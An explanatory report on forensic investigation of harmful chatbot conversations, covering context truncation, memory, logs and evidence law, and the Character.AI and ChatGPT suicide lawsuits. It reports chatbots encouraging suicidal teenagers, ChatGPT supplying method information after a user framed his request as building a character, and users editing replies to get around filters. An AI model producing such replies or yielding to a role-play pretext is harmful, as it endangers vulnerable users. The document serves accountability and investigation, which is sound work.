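# Investigating harmful chatbot conversations after the fact

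## What a chatbot conversation leaves behind, and who holds it

A chatbot is a program that holds conversations in ordinary language. Nearly all current chatbots run on a large language model, which a company has trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are general assistants. Companion services such as Character.AI and Chai instead offer characters, most of them made by other users, and a person may talk with one character for months. According to 404 Media's *Lobotomized Character.ai Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like*, families of users who killed themselves after using Character.AI are suing the company, and so is the state of Pennsylvania, after characters on the service claimed to be licensed medical professionals.

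Lawyers, coroners, regulators and chatbot companies have to work from records when they investigate a harmful conversation. The most familiar record is the transcript, the visible exchange of messages between the user and the chatbot, which relatives can sometimes find on a phone. The model writes each reply from the context rather than the transcript. The context is everything the service gave the model before that reply, including text the user never saw. Transcript and context can differ a good deal because of what happens between a user's message and the reply.

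### From message to reply

When a user of a companion service sends a message, the service first assembles the context. The context usually starts with a system prompt, the standing instructions from the company or the character's creator. Users of Chai had made about five million characters by the time of Chaiverse's developer guide, *Prompt Guiding Explained*. For each character, the model receives a name, a description of the character's personality, and a sample conversation that the creator wrote to show how the character talks.

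Memory comes next, in the form of stored facts or summaries from earlier chats. Hwb's *Character.AI*, a Welsh Government guide for families, explains that characters on that service draw on recent chats and that users can choose information for a character to keep permanently. A service may also add retrieved text, such as passages found by searching a set of documents. The current chat goes in last, or as much of it as fits.

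A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so often not everything fits. The limit is measured in tokens, which average roughly three quarters of an English word. Services differ in what they cut. Character.AI's software for building prompts, Prompt Poet, removes the oldest messages first, according to documentation that the security company Socket reproduces. Chai, according to its guide, always keeps the character's personality, up to half of the available space, and trims the sample conversation from its beginning as the real one grows. (The guide's default limit of 512 tokens, a few hundred words, is an old figure.) *How Does Prompt Truncation Work?*, from Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, describes an automatic setting that drops the least relevant retrieved documents first and never removes the last few messages. On the character-chat app Storychat, the limit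 depends on what the user pays: 8K tokens on the free plan, then 16K, 32K and 64K, with a setting that can raise it to a million.

Given the context, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process, called sampling, until the reply is finished. A setting called temperature controls how often unlikely tokens are picked. Because the choice is random, a second run on the same context may produce different words.

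The model writing the replies can change in the middle of a chat. BGR's *OpenAI Monitors ChatGPT Chats To Keep Everyone Safe* includes an October 2025 post in which OpenAI announced that sensitive parts of ChatGPT conversations would go to a model called GPT-5 Instant. A single transcript may therefore contain output from two or more models. Companies also withdraw models, and 404 Media reports that Character.AI replaced several that users liked with a set called Pipsqueak 2.

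Safety classifiers, separate models that score messages for risks such as self-harm or violence, may check the user's message, the reply or both. ConductAtlas' *Character.ai Community Guidelines*, an archive copy of the company's rules, describes classifiers that filter the model's responses, with additional, stricter ones for users under 18. According to Anthropic's *Our approach to user safety*, the company has filters on prompts that can block a reply, and it may temporarily make them more sensitive for users who repeatedly break its rules. Two people can therefore send the same message to the same model and get different treatment because of a setting on one person's account.

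The service may write a log, an automatic record of how it handled the message. Logs vary in detail, but a full record of the context is technically quite ordinary. *Introducing Mindview*, from Convai, a company that supplies characters for games and other software, describes a tool that shows developers the session number, the model's name and the complete prompt for a given turn. Whether a companion service keeps such a record for millions of private chats depends on storage costs, privacy, and whether anyone there expected to need it.

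### A complete transcript with a lost context

In an invented case, Mara has exchanged 400 messages with a companion character over several weeks. The model's context holds 8,000 tokens. The system prompt and the character's personality take up 1,500, and memory entries and room for the reply take up another 500, which leaves 6,000 for the chat. At an average of 50 tokens a message, the model receives only the latest 120 messages, numbers 281 to 400. It therefore doesn't receive message 12, in which Mara wrote that her brother had died in March and that she did not want to go on without him. When she writes in message 400, "I'm going to see my brother tonight," the character replies that this sounds lovely and that she should give him a hug.

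Anyone who reads the transcript from the top will see a chatbot cheering on a bereaved woman who has just hinted at suicide. The transcript is complete and accurate, but message 12, where Mara said her brother had died, had dropped out of the context long before the chatbot replied. The only memory entry about him that night was "Mara is close to her brother," so the model had no information about his death when it wrote the reply. Two days later, a background process reviewed the old chats and changed the entry to "Mara's brother died in March." An investigator who opens the account a month afterwards will find the death in both the transcript and memory, and may well conclude, mistakenly, that the model had that information at the time.

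That does not clear the company, but the fault would then lie in how the service selects text for the context, and perhaps in the absence of any alarm when message 12 arrived, rather than in how the model handles a plain warning. Mara's subscription matters too. Her whole chat comes to 20,000 tokens, so under limits like Storychat's, most of it would be left out of the context on the free plan and all of it would fit on the 32K plan, though the transcript would be the same on either plan.

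The surviving records can also make the model look less well informed than it was. That would have happened if the memory entry had already mentioned the death that night and Mara had deleted the entry the next morning.

ChatGPT's memory now works much like the rewritten entry. When OpenAI began testing the feature, ChatGPT stored separate facts that "aren't linked to specific conversations," according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024). In April 2025 it began to draw on all of a user's past chats as well. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, from June 2026, introduces a stronger version of a background process that combines material from many conversations and revises it over time. In OpenAI's example, the process rewrites an entry about a planned July trip to Singapore in the past tense, and adds the year, once the trip is over. The memory page an investigator sees is therefore poor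 evidence of what the model received months earlier.

Below a reply, ChatGPT may list "Sources", such as a past chat or a saved memory that contributed to the answer. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that the list may not show every factor and that shared links leave it out, so a relative who preserves a conversation by sharing a link does not preserve the list. Some plans include a version history for saved memories, which would be worth checking early. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory that came from it, and OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days.

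OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier chats written by a specially trained model. They enter ChatGPT's context only when there seems to be a serious risk of suicide, self-harm or violence. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time. They are separate from ordinary memory, and according to the help page, switching memory off does not stop limited safety uses of context. In more than 4,000 internal evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factuality. The factuality score is good but leaves room for mistakes. An investigator would want to read the summary itself, because an error in it could explain a wrong reply.

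How much of this a transcript can show depends partly on the chatbot's design. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, points out that Claude looks up earlier chats through tool calls that the user can see, so the conversation records when Claude drew on them. He contrasts this with ChatGPT's memory, which he had criticised as opaque.

### The records and their uses

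The table lists the records that an investigator may want. The last column gives the usual holder, and individual services will differ.

| Record | What an investigator can learn from it | Usual holder |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | What the user and the chatbot wrote, and in what order | User's account or device; company |
| Context of each reply, with system prompt, memory and retrieved text | What the model had to work from, and which messages had dropped out | Company, if it logged the context |
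| Model version and settings, such as temperature | Which model wrote the reply, and what a later test must reproduce | Company, or the firm that supplies its model |
| Change logs | Whether an update came shortly before the harm | Company that trains or configures the model |
| Safety classifier scores | Whether an automatic check picked up a risk, and when | Company |
| Human review notes | Whether an employee looked at the conversation, and what that person decided | Company |
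| Account data | The user's stated age, subscription, parental controls and any stricter filters | Company; partly the user |
| Edits and deletions | Whether the visible words are the ones the model produced, and who removed what | Company |

Much of this inventory follows *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), which sets out which records help to identify which kind of cause. The paper is about agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser, but its scheme carries over fairly well to chatbots. It separates system factors (training, system prompts, and the surrounding code that feeds the model its input), contextual factors (the task, the tools, the information at hand) and "cognitive errors", which are flaws visible in the output, such as overlooking an important input. The paper does not use that last term to imply a human-like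 mind. Mara's case looks like an oversight by the model when only the transcript is available, but the context points to a system factor, because the code had already removed the message.

For that reason, Ezell and colleagues want companies to log the inputs and outputs of each component, including filters, with times and identifiers. Incident reports would include the exact model version and harmless settings such as temperature. The company would keep the full logs, which contain private material, and investigators could request them. Some business customers have agreements under which the provider stores nothing by default, and Ezell and colleagues concede that a thorough investigation may then be impossible.

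Human review notes differ from the other records because they can establish that somebody at the company read a message, whereas a classifier score on its own establishes only that software assigned it a number. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems flag accounts or conversations, and trained staff then assess them by looking at the surrounding conversation and at patterns over time. The staff may dismiss a case, ban the user or escalate it for a deeper look, and OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Each of these decisions could leave a record of when and why it was made.

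Investigators can easily forget that users may have edited the chatbot's replies. Character.AI has let users do this, but it restricted editing for teenagers because some used it to get around the filters, according to TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore*. Where a service allows editing, a shocking line under the character's name may have been written by the user. An edited line may also become part of the context for later replies and push them in the same direction.

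Some evidence sits on the user's own device, which may be the only place to look if the user ran the model there. For *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026), researchers tested three popular programs on two operating systems. They entered the same ten prompts on six test machines, shut the machines down, and searched copies of the disks for Ollama's history file, LM Studio's saved conversations and, for llama.cpp, the computer's general record of typed commands. Agents can leave more on a disk than their users saw. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of the agent OpenClaw, advises investigators to separate the full internal transcript from the part the user could observe. With an ordinary chatbot app on a phone, the family holds the visible part of the record and the company holds the rest.

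Device evidence needs careful handling to survive a challenge in court. *Digital Forensic Investigation of the ChatGPT Windows Application* (2025) describes the usual method, a chain of custody, in which investigators document everyone who handles an item and compute its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. A hash can show that a file hasn't changed since the hash was taken, but not that the file was genuine at that point. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (2026), a study of how to reconstruct events from agent logs, also distinguishes detecting alteration from proving where a record came from. It recommends that exports keep the original records with their order and identifiers, label machine-written accounts as such, and mark withheld fields. If a company provides only a summary of a chat without the message numbers, its findings are harder to check.

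### Three levels of access

Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, propose a general process for investigating AI systems after an incident, with four phases: collection, preservation, analysis and reporting. They organise it by what the investigator can access, arguing that the type of system alone does not determine which evidence is available.

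White-box access lets an investigator examine the model's weights (the numbers set by training), the training data and the process that produced the model. Grey-box access covers the deployment's logs, system prompts, retrieved documents and configuration, but not the model itself. Black-box access covers only inputs, outputs, timing and whatever else is visible from outside, and the investigator needs the cooperation of whoever holds the model to get anything more. These levels are idealised, and a real investigator may have logs but no system prompts, or only a transcript.

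The paper's running example is also invented, so it illustrates the scheme but does not test it. A financial firm's AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. The model's provider, with white-box access, traces the behaviour to tampered training examples and reports this with high confidence. The firm, with grey-box access, can show with medium confidence that a suspicious entry in its document store does not reproduce the behaviour on its own and that its policy checks ran as configured. The regulator has only transcripts and reported version names, and then learns that the provider has updated the model. Using a substitute model, it can show a pattern of harmful output but cannot tell whether the cause lay in the original model or its input, so its confidence is low.

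In a case involving a companion chatbot, a family with the user's phone has black-box access. A company that runs its characters on another firm's model has grey-box access, and a company that trains its own model has white-box access.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun also rank evidence by how quickly it decays. They adapt an established rule of computer forensics, which is to collect the most fleeting material first. Their order for AI systems runs as follows:

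1. Working memory of the AI chips, which may be overwritten within or between requests
2. The assembled context
3. Network traffic and tool calls in transit
4. Ordinary computer memory of the machines that serve the model
5. Logs
6. Stores of documents for retrieval
7. Records of an agent's actions, and its accumulated memory
8. The model's weights
9. Training data and the history of how the model came about

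The authors call recovery of the first item largely aspirational. The second, the context, matters most in Mara's case, and it is usually lost once the request ends unless the service logs it. The rest of the order needs some adjustment for chatbots. Memory ranks seventh, among the fairly durable items, though the authors warn that it changes and that investigators should copy it at a known time. But a memory that a background process keeps rewriting may be out of date within days, well before the company deletes a log it keeps for a month. The ranking omits human review notes because it covers a model's machinery and not the decisions of staff.

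The paper calls the result of this order the "volatility reachability inversion." The evidence that disappears fastest survives only if someone had already set up logging. The evidence that lasts, especially weights and training data, often does most to explain a failure, and it usually stays with the provider. So the party that was hurt first often has the most trouble getting the evidence that best explains the incident. This argument is convincing when investigators suspect tampered training data. When someone dies after talking with a companion chatbot, it is usually more pressing to find out what the model had in its context and what the company knew. The family is then worse off than the inversion suggests, because the context is short-lived and the company holds it.

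Another gap is which model wrote the messages. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped record that ties an observed reply to the exact model version, configuration, retrieved material and serving conditions behind it. Without one, anyone testing a chatbot from outside has to assume that it is still the same system that wrote the harmful messages. That assumption would be wrong for any conversation with a model that has since been replaced, as happened at Character.AI.

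The workflow is presented as "a first scaffold, not a validated standard", and nobody has yet evaluated it across a set of real investigations. Its advice for people outside the provider is still sensible: they should save the messages with their times and any version information, and ask the provider for its records early, before an update makes the behaviour harder to reproduce.

A provider may refuse to share a conversation, and even a parent has limited rights to see it. According to OpenAI's account of community safety, parents can link their accounts to a teenager's and may be alerted to signs of acute distress, but they are not shown the conversations. In the United States, a lawsuit can force a provider to produce records, but what it yields depends on retention, legal holds and discovery. Retention is how long a company keeps a log before deleting it, usually on its own schedule.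 A legal hold is a duty to suspend that deletion for records that may matter in a lawsuit, and it generally begins once a party can reasonably expect to be sued. Discovery is the stage at which each side must hand over relevant records, and it can move a family from black-box access to something like grey-box access, within limits set by the court. A hold protects only records that still exist when it begins, and a court cannot order a company to produce a context that its servers never recorded.

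## Garcia v. Character Technologies: recovering a companion bot's messages and proving who wrote them

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Orlando, Florida, killed himself on 28 February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, along with its two founders and Google. It was the first suit in a US federal court to accuse an AI company of causing a user's death, according to Barron's *A Teen in Love With a Chatbot Killed Himself* (*The New York Times Magazine*, 2025). Garcia built the original complaint largely on chats she had recovered herself, before discovery could give her access to the company's records.

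### From the phone to the account

The police searched the phone first. Garcia gave them the passcode, and a detective found Character.AI open to a chat between Setzer and a character modelled on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. Garcia had never heard of the app. Setzer's parents had checked the social media on his phone while he was alive and found nothing worrying, because they did not know to look for Character.AI. CBS News' *A mom thought her daughter was texting friends before her suicide* (2025) reports that the mother of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado who killed herself after using Character.AI, had likewise assumed that her daughter was texting friends.

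Over the next two months, Garcia investigated her son's digital life. The family had linked his Apple account to her email address, so she could reset his password and log in to Character.AI as him. There she recovered part of his chat history, including conversations with the Daenerys character and with others. She also found a journal in his bedroom where he wrote about Daenerys as a real person. Software updates could not change the journal, and it is good evidence of what he believed, but it cannot prove what the model wrote.

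The recovery was incomplete, and Garcia could not tell how much was missing. Garcia's *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (2024) lists two usernames and three personas (descriptions of himself that Setzer used in chats) and states that there may have been others. Setzer had once borrowed her computer, set up a new email address and used it to open another Character.AI account, so a family that gets into one account can't assume it is the only one. The company can search for any others more easily than the family can, for example by tracing the monthly subscription that Setzer paid with his debit card.

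Even the last exchange, the most widely quoted in the case, appears in slightly different versions. In Garcia's later Senate testimony, Setzer asks what the character would say if he could "come home to you right now". Barron's version lacks "to you". The difference doesn't matter here, but an investigator would want the company's original of any disputed message.

### The last messages and the "trade secrets"

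Garcia (2025), in *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, told a Senate subcommittee that September that she had learned through the lawsuit of other statements her son made in the minutes before he died. Her lawyers had read them and referred to them in a court filing eight days before the hearing, but she had not read them herself. She testified that the company had claimed the messages were its confidential "trade secrets".

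That is Garcia's description of the company's position. American courts often let lawyers read a document that their own client may not see, usually to keep one business's secrets from another. A trade secret claim is much easier to understand for a system prompt or a filter's settings than for a boy's own words. If the company's concern was technical information stored beside the messages, it could have blacked out those fields and given his mother the rest. Garcia asked Congress to guarantee that companies could not use trade secret claims to keep parents from their children's data.

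A reader's impression of the bot also depends on which chats they see. In one exchange in the complaint, Setzer doubts whether a plan for suicide would work, and the Daenerys character replies that this is no reason not to go through with it. Barron, who published several of the chats for the first time, describes a more mixed record. The character would try to dissuade Setzer when he used words such as "suicide", but urged him on when he wrote that he was trying to get to her. A separate therapist character suggested that he talk to family or friends, or contact a suicide hotline.

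Barron attributes the difference to the way models respond to the exact words a user types. That is plausible, but the context may also have mattered. As in Mara's case, an investigator would need to know whether Setzer's plain statements about suicide were still in the model's context when the character told him to come home, which the visible messages cannot show.

No trial tested this evidence. On 21 May 2025, the court granted part of the company's motion to dismiss and denied the rest, which let the case go ahead. At that stage a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they would amount to a legal wrong, so neither side had to prove who wrote which message. The company had argued that its chatbots' output was speech under the First Amendment, but Garcia said the court had so far rejected that defence. The judge set a trial for November 2026, but in January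 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle this suit and four related ones. The suits came from families who say their teenagers killed or harmed themselves after using the chatbots, CBS News reported.

### Who wrote the character's words

On Character.AI, the words under a character's name could come from the model, the user in the chat, or the character's creator. Who wrote them matters legally because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects online services from liability for content that other people supply. Garcia pleaded from the outset that the company itself had produced the harmful messages.

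When a user rewrote a character's reply, the word "edited" appeared below it. Garcia acknowledges in the complaint that some of the replies she recovered had this label. She could not tell whether the original wording had been more or less harmful, and she alleges that the company has or should have the originals. She states that, as far as she knows, the complaint's screenshots contain no edits except where the label appears.

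Jerry Ruoti, head of trust and safety at the company, responded for it in CBS News' *Florida mother files lawsuit against AI company over teen son's death*. He said an investigation had confirmed that "in a number of instances" the user rewrote replies to make them explicit, and that the user had written the most sexually graphic ones.

Both accounts could be true. Ruoti did not identify the messages, so an outsider can't match his claim to the screenshots. His statement covers sexual content but not the exchanges about suicide or coming home. It also implies that the company could tell edited text from the model's own, which Garcia could not do. The company had some reason to be careful, since discovery might have exposed a false claim. Still, a conclusion drawn from private records, with no messages or times attached, is weak evidence until the other side can check it.

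The time of each edit would matter too. Setzer could not have made an edit dated after 28 February 2024, and Garcia had access to the account after that. Neither side suggests that she changed anything. But a family that logs in to a live account should expect to be asked whether it changed anything, and a screen recording and written notes of each step would help to answer that.

The parents of two young users in Texas sued in December 2024. They allege, among other things, that a character told a 17-year-old who had complained about limits on his screen time that it sympathised with children who murder their parents. Their lawyers stated that nobody had edited any of the chats cited in the suit, according to Michigan Public's *Lawsuit*, an NPR report. The company declined to comment on the suit. It could disprove a false statement with a single log entry, so inventing one would be fairly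 risky. But if the lawyers relied on the absence of the "edited" label, their statement is only as reliable as the label. An edited message could appear without it if the app failed to apply the label or if a screenshot was cropped just below the message.

Regenerated replies can be harder to detect, because the visible chat may contain no sign of them. When a user asks for another answer to the same message, the service samples again, and the chat continues from whichever version the user keeps. If a model gives a disturbing answer to some message 5% of the time, a user who generates 20 independent answers has a 64% chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰). If the user keeps that answer, it will look like the character's ordinary response in the transcript.

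The model wrote that reply, and a company that offers 20 attempts has some responsibility for the twentieth. But a jury may judge a message that a teenager got on the first try differently from one he kept regenerating replies to get. The discarded replies are also evidence, because the user probably read them. If one of them encouraged him to hurt himself, a transcript of only the replies he kept would leave that out.

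The character's creator influences the messages more indirectly. Creators on Character.AI supply a name, a tagline, a description of up to 500 characters, a greeting, and a longer "definition" that usually contains sample dialogue. According to the complaint, the greeting is the only text a creator writes word for word, and the service displays the creator's username beside it. The model generates everything after that. Creators can't read other people's chats with their characters, so they would make poor witnesses to what a character wrote.

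Garcia argues that creators have little real control over their characters, and her side ran tests in June 2024 to support this. A tester created one character with an instruction never to kiss anyone or be sexual, and it broke the instruction after a few exchanges. A second character, whose definition ruled out telling stories, told one as soon as the tester asked. The tests show that a harmless definition does not guarantee harmless replies. But they took only about two hours in total, four months after Setzer's death, and used different characters, so they can't establish what the Daenerys character's definition contained in February or how closely the model followed it. Repeating them today would be harder because, as TechRadar reported, Character.AI later moved users under 18 to a separate model.

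A character's name and picture don't reliably show who made it, either. Fortune (2025) reported that in March 2025 Garcia's lawyers found several characters on the platform that used her dead son's picture and were meant to imitate his personality, along with a call feature that used his voice. One of the lawyers said the company had acknowledged that the characters broke its terms and was working to remove them. Before removing such a character, a company should save its definition and its creator's account details, which may be the only evidence of who made it.

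### A log that keeps the original words

To settle disputes like these, a log has to add a new entry for every event and never overwrite an old one. The following exchange is invented.

| Time | Event | Author | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:04:10 | First reply, later discarded | Model | "You should talk to your sister about this." |
| 21:04:31 | Regenerated reply | Model | "Nobody at home understands you." |
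| 21:05:02 | Edit of that reply | User's account | "Nobody at home understands you like I do." |
| 21:05:40 | Message | User's account | "I know." |
| 21:05:42 | Next reply | Model | "Then stay here with me." |

The model's first answer was sensible, but the user rejected it. The model then wrote the remark about home, and the user added three words to it. The edited line entered the context for the final reply as though the model had written all of it. The transcript would contain only the last three lines, with the word "edited" under the first, so a reader might well suspect that the user had written the whole remark.

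The log should include the original text, the edited text and the discarded alternatives, with an author and a time for each. An account name is not always enough to identify the author, because a parent or friend may use the same login, so a record of the device would help. Each entry should also point to the versions of the character's definition and the user's persona in use at the time. If the company still has the exact model, it could also check how likely the model was to generate a disputed line.

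Storage is a weak reason not to keep discarded replies and the original text of edited lines, since ten thousand replies of 300 characters each take up about three megabytes. Privacy is a stronger reason, because discarded replies can be as intimate as the ones a user keeps, and someone who rewrites a line may reasonably expect the old one to be gone. A company could partly address this by deleting the old text after a fixed period unless a legal hold applies.

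### Getting a transcript into court

A party that offers a transcript in a US federal court must first authenticate it. Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the party to produce enough evidence for a jury to reasonably find that the transcript is what the party claims it is. This is a low standard, and the jury can still decide that the transcript is false or incomplete.

If the case had gone to trial, the detective could have testified to what she saw on the phone, and Garcia could have explained how she got into the account. Details that few other people knew, such as the names of Setzer's personas, would have helped show that the chats were his. The company could also have certified its own copy in writing, which the rules allow for electronic records, instead of sending an engineer to court.

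Whether the edited replies were a problem would depend on what Garcia claimed the transcript was. They would be no obstacle if she offered it as a record of what appeared on her son's screen, since the edited words did appear there. To offer it as a record of what the company's model wrote, she would need some way to deal with every line marked "edited".

Another route, Rule 901(b)(9), lets a party describe the system that produced a record and show that its results are accurate. Critics object that this wording confuses authentication with reliability, according to *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay on how federal courts have applied the rule since 2020. With a chatbot log, the software must record the messages accurately, but the messages themselves can be nonsense and still be authentic.

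Attempts to write new rules for AI evidence have stalled. In August 2025, the federal judiciary published a draft Rule 707 for comment. It covered machine output that would be expert testimony if it came from a human witness. A party offering such output without an expert would have had to show that it met the reliability tests for expert testimony. According to the law firm Proskauer, one example was an AI diagnostic report used in a malpractice case to argue that a doctor had missed something. In an abstract published in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin describes the gap that worries the drafters: no current rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

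The draft drew more than 70 written comments. Most commentators found the term "machine-generated" too broad, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to these rules. In May 2026 the committee declined to recommend the draft. It prepared a narrower version that covers only AI, ordinarily requires an expert to explain the system, and requires a party to give notice before using the evidence.

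The committee has also worked on a Rule 901(c) for deepfakes. A party alleging that AI had fabricated an item would have to make a threshold showing. According to the law firm Baker Botts, the other side would then have to prove that the item was more likely than not authentic, which is a higher standard than the present one. The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether either rule is needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put Rule 707, in any form, more than three years from taking effect. More recently, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

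Neither draft rule would have changed much for Garcia. She would have offered the character's messages as the thing that harmed her son, not as expert opinion. Rule 707 might matter for other records in a chatbot case. For example, a family that offered a safety classifier's score as proof that a message was suicidal might need an expert to explain the classifier. Rule 901(c) could apply if a company alleged that AI had fabricated a screenshot, but it would not help a court work out which words in a genuine chat came from the user.

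### When the model runs on the user's own computer

Setzer's chats existed in an account and on the company's servers. When someone runs a model at home instead, the chance of recovering a chat depends heavily on the program. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, published in March 2026, reports the results of disk searches, which are shown in the table. The results were the same on Windows and Linux.

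| Program and use | Prompts recovered | Replies recovered |
|---|---|---|
| LM Studio | 100% | 100% |
| Ollama, prompts typed at the command line | 100% | None in the history file |
| llama.cpp, prompt included in the command that starts it | 100% | None in the command history |
| llama.cpp, interactive chat | 0% | None in the command history |

LM Studio's files also preserved the times, the model's identity and the settings. Ollama's history file omits prompts that another program sends to Ollama, so a companion app built on it might leave nothing in that file. The only record of an interactive chat in llama.cpp may be in the computer's working memory, which an investigator has to copy before anyone closes the program or turns off the machine.

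These results come from ten prompts on clean test machines, and the study assumes the user has not encrypted the disk or taken other advanced steps to hide the evidence. LM Studio's perfect score also covers only the transcript, not the context. The program puts the user's words into a template before sending them to the model, and the finished prompt appears only in a live stream that is lost unless someone saves it.

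Recovering a file doesn't prove who wrote its contents. LM Studio stores chats as readable text, which the computer's owner could alter before an investigator arrives. A court can order Character Technologies to produce its own copy of a Character.AI chat for comparison, but a chat with a model that runs entirely on a home computer may have no second copy.

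## The Raine and Adams lawsuits against OpenAI: a chat history read two ways, and one withheld

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, found the chats when they searched his devices, and in August they sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They had a much fuller history than Garcia, who had recovered only part of her son's messages and had to argue about who wrote them. The two sides in the Raine case have mostly argued about what the chats mean.

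That same August, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Greenwich, Connecticut. He too had talked with ChatGPT for months. Adams' estate sued OpenAI in December, but the estate didn't have his complete chats.

### Two readings of Adam Raine's chats

The *First Amended Complaint*, filed by Edelson PC for the Raines, traces Adam's use of ChatGPT from geometry questions in September 2024 to his death seven months later, and relies heavily on quotations. In December he wrote that it was calming to know he could commit suicide, and ChatGPT replied that many anxious people find solace in imagining an "escape hatch". In March he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans in his room so that someone would find it and stop him. ChatGPT asked him not to, and said, "Let's make this space the first place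 where someone actually sees you." When he worried that his parents would blame themselves, it told him that he did not "owe them survival" and offered to help him write them a letter. The parents also allege that ChatGPT gave him detailed information about methods and, on the last night, answered technical questions about his preparations.

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company argued that a full reading of the chat history shows that Adam Raine's death "was not caused by ChatGPT", and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also cited his statements that he had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used ChatGPT. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) adds that, according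 to the company, he told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people in his life in the weeks before he died.

OpenAI objected in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint contained "selective portions of his chats that require more context". It filed the transcripts under seal, which kept them from the public. By 17 December the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed, so the parents were asking for more of the record to be public than OpenAI had. That makes it harder to argue that they were hiding the rest of the conversation.

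Still, the complaint contains a clear example of selective quotation. In one exchange from March, the lawyers replace ChatGPT's first reply with a five-word summary in square brackets, saying that it "[i]nitially resists, providing crisis resources". Adam then wrote that he was building a character, and the lawyers quote at length from the reply in which ChatGPT gave him the information. A jury should be able to read both replies, though the full exchange might not help OpenAI much, since it would also show how little it took to get past the refusal.

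The complaint also supports some of OpenAI's account. It includes Adam's message that he had been suicidal since he was about 11, and it states that ChatGPT sometimes gave him crisis resources and suggested that he reach out for help. According to a press account in the AI Incident Database, his father saw in the chats messages pointing to a help line "again and again." So the two sides agree on much of what the transcript contains.

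Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts are relevant to what caused his death, and OpenAI is entitled to raise them. But it knows about them partly because he described them to ChatGPT. A message about years of suicidal thinking is evidence both that he was at risk before he used the chatbot and that he told the chatbot about that risk.

The parents' lawyers claim more than a transcript can show when they write that by 21 March ChatGPT "had the full history of Adam's suicidal ideation". That history was in the account, but as in Mara's case, the model may have received only part of it. The lawyers also allege that ChatGPT's memory recorded his age and his description of the chatbot as his "primary lifeline". This would be better evidence if OpenAI's records show when those entries were made and which replies used them. The last conversation contains more direct evidence, because in it ChatGPT mentioned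 the date in August on which Adam had said he planned to die. Unless ChatGPT guessed the date, it was in the context, either from the same chat or from memory.

PolitiFact quotes J. Eli Wade-Scott, one of the family's lawyers, who called it disingenuous for OpenAI to shift liability and pointed out that ChatGPT was the last thing Adam talked to. That is a fair argument about the final messages, and the more than 100 earlier referrals don't change what those messages said. OpenAI also argued that Adam had broken its terms of use. According to PC Gamer, the family's lead lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had engaged with ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

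### What the counts leave out

Both sides also count what appears in the chat history, and so did *The Washington Post*, using account data from the parents' lawyers, according to *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT* (Mukesh, 2025). The *Post*'s analysis, published on 27 December 2025, found 74 suicide warnings and 243 mentions of hanging. Storyboard18 specifies that ChatGPT made those 243 mentions between December and April, far more than Adam did. However, it credits the figure to the family's lawyers, so it isn't entirely clear who did the counting.

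| Count | Who reported it | What a reader would still need |
|---|---|---|
| 213 mentions of suicide by Adam, 1,275 by ChatGPT | Parents' lawyers | How much text each side wrote, and how many of ChatGPT's mentions were in warnings |
| 42 discussions of hanging | Parents' lawyers | Where one discussion ends and the next begins |
| 243 mentions of hanging by ChatGPT | *The Washington Post*, from the lawyers' data | How many replies contained them, and what those replies were doing |
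| 74 suicide warnings | *The Washington Post*, from the lawyers' data | What came before and after each warning |
| More than 100 directions to seek help | OpenAI | What counted as a direction, and the dates |
| 377 messages flagged for self-harm | Parents' lawyers | Who wrote each message, and when the classifier scored it |

OpenAI's total and the newspaper's count of 74 warnings could both be right. Carrier Management (2025) quotes OpenAI's lawyers as counting referrals to "crisis resources and trusted individuals", while Storyboard18 describes the 74 warnings as hotline alerts, a narrower category. A suggestion that Adam talk to his brother would be in OpenAI's total but not in the newspaper's. Similarly, 42 discussions could easily contain 243 mentions, at about six each.

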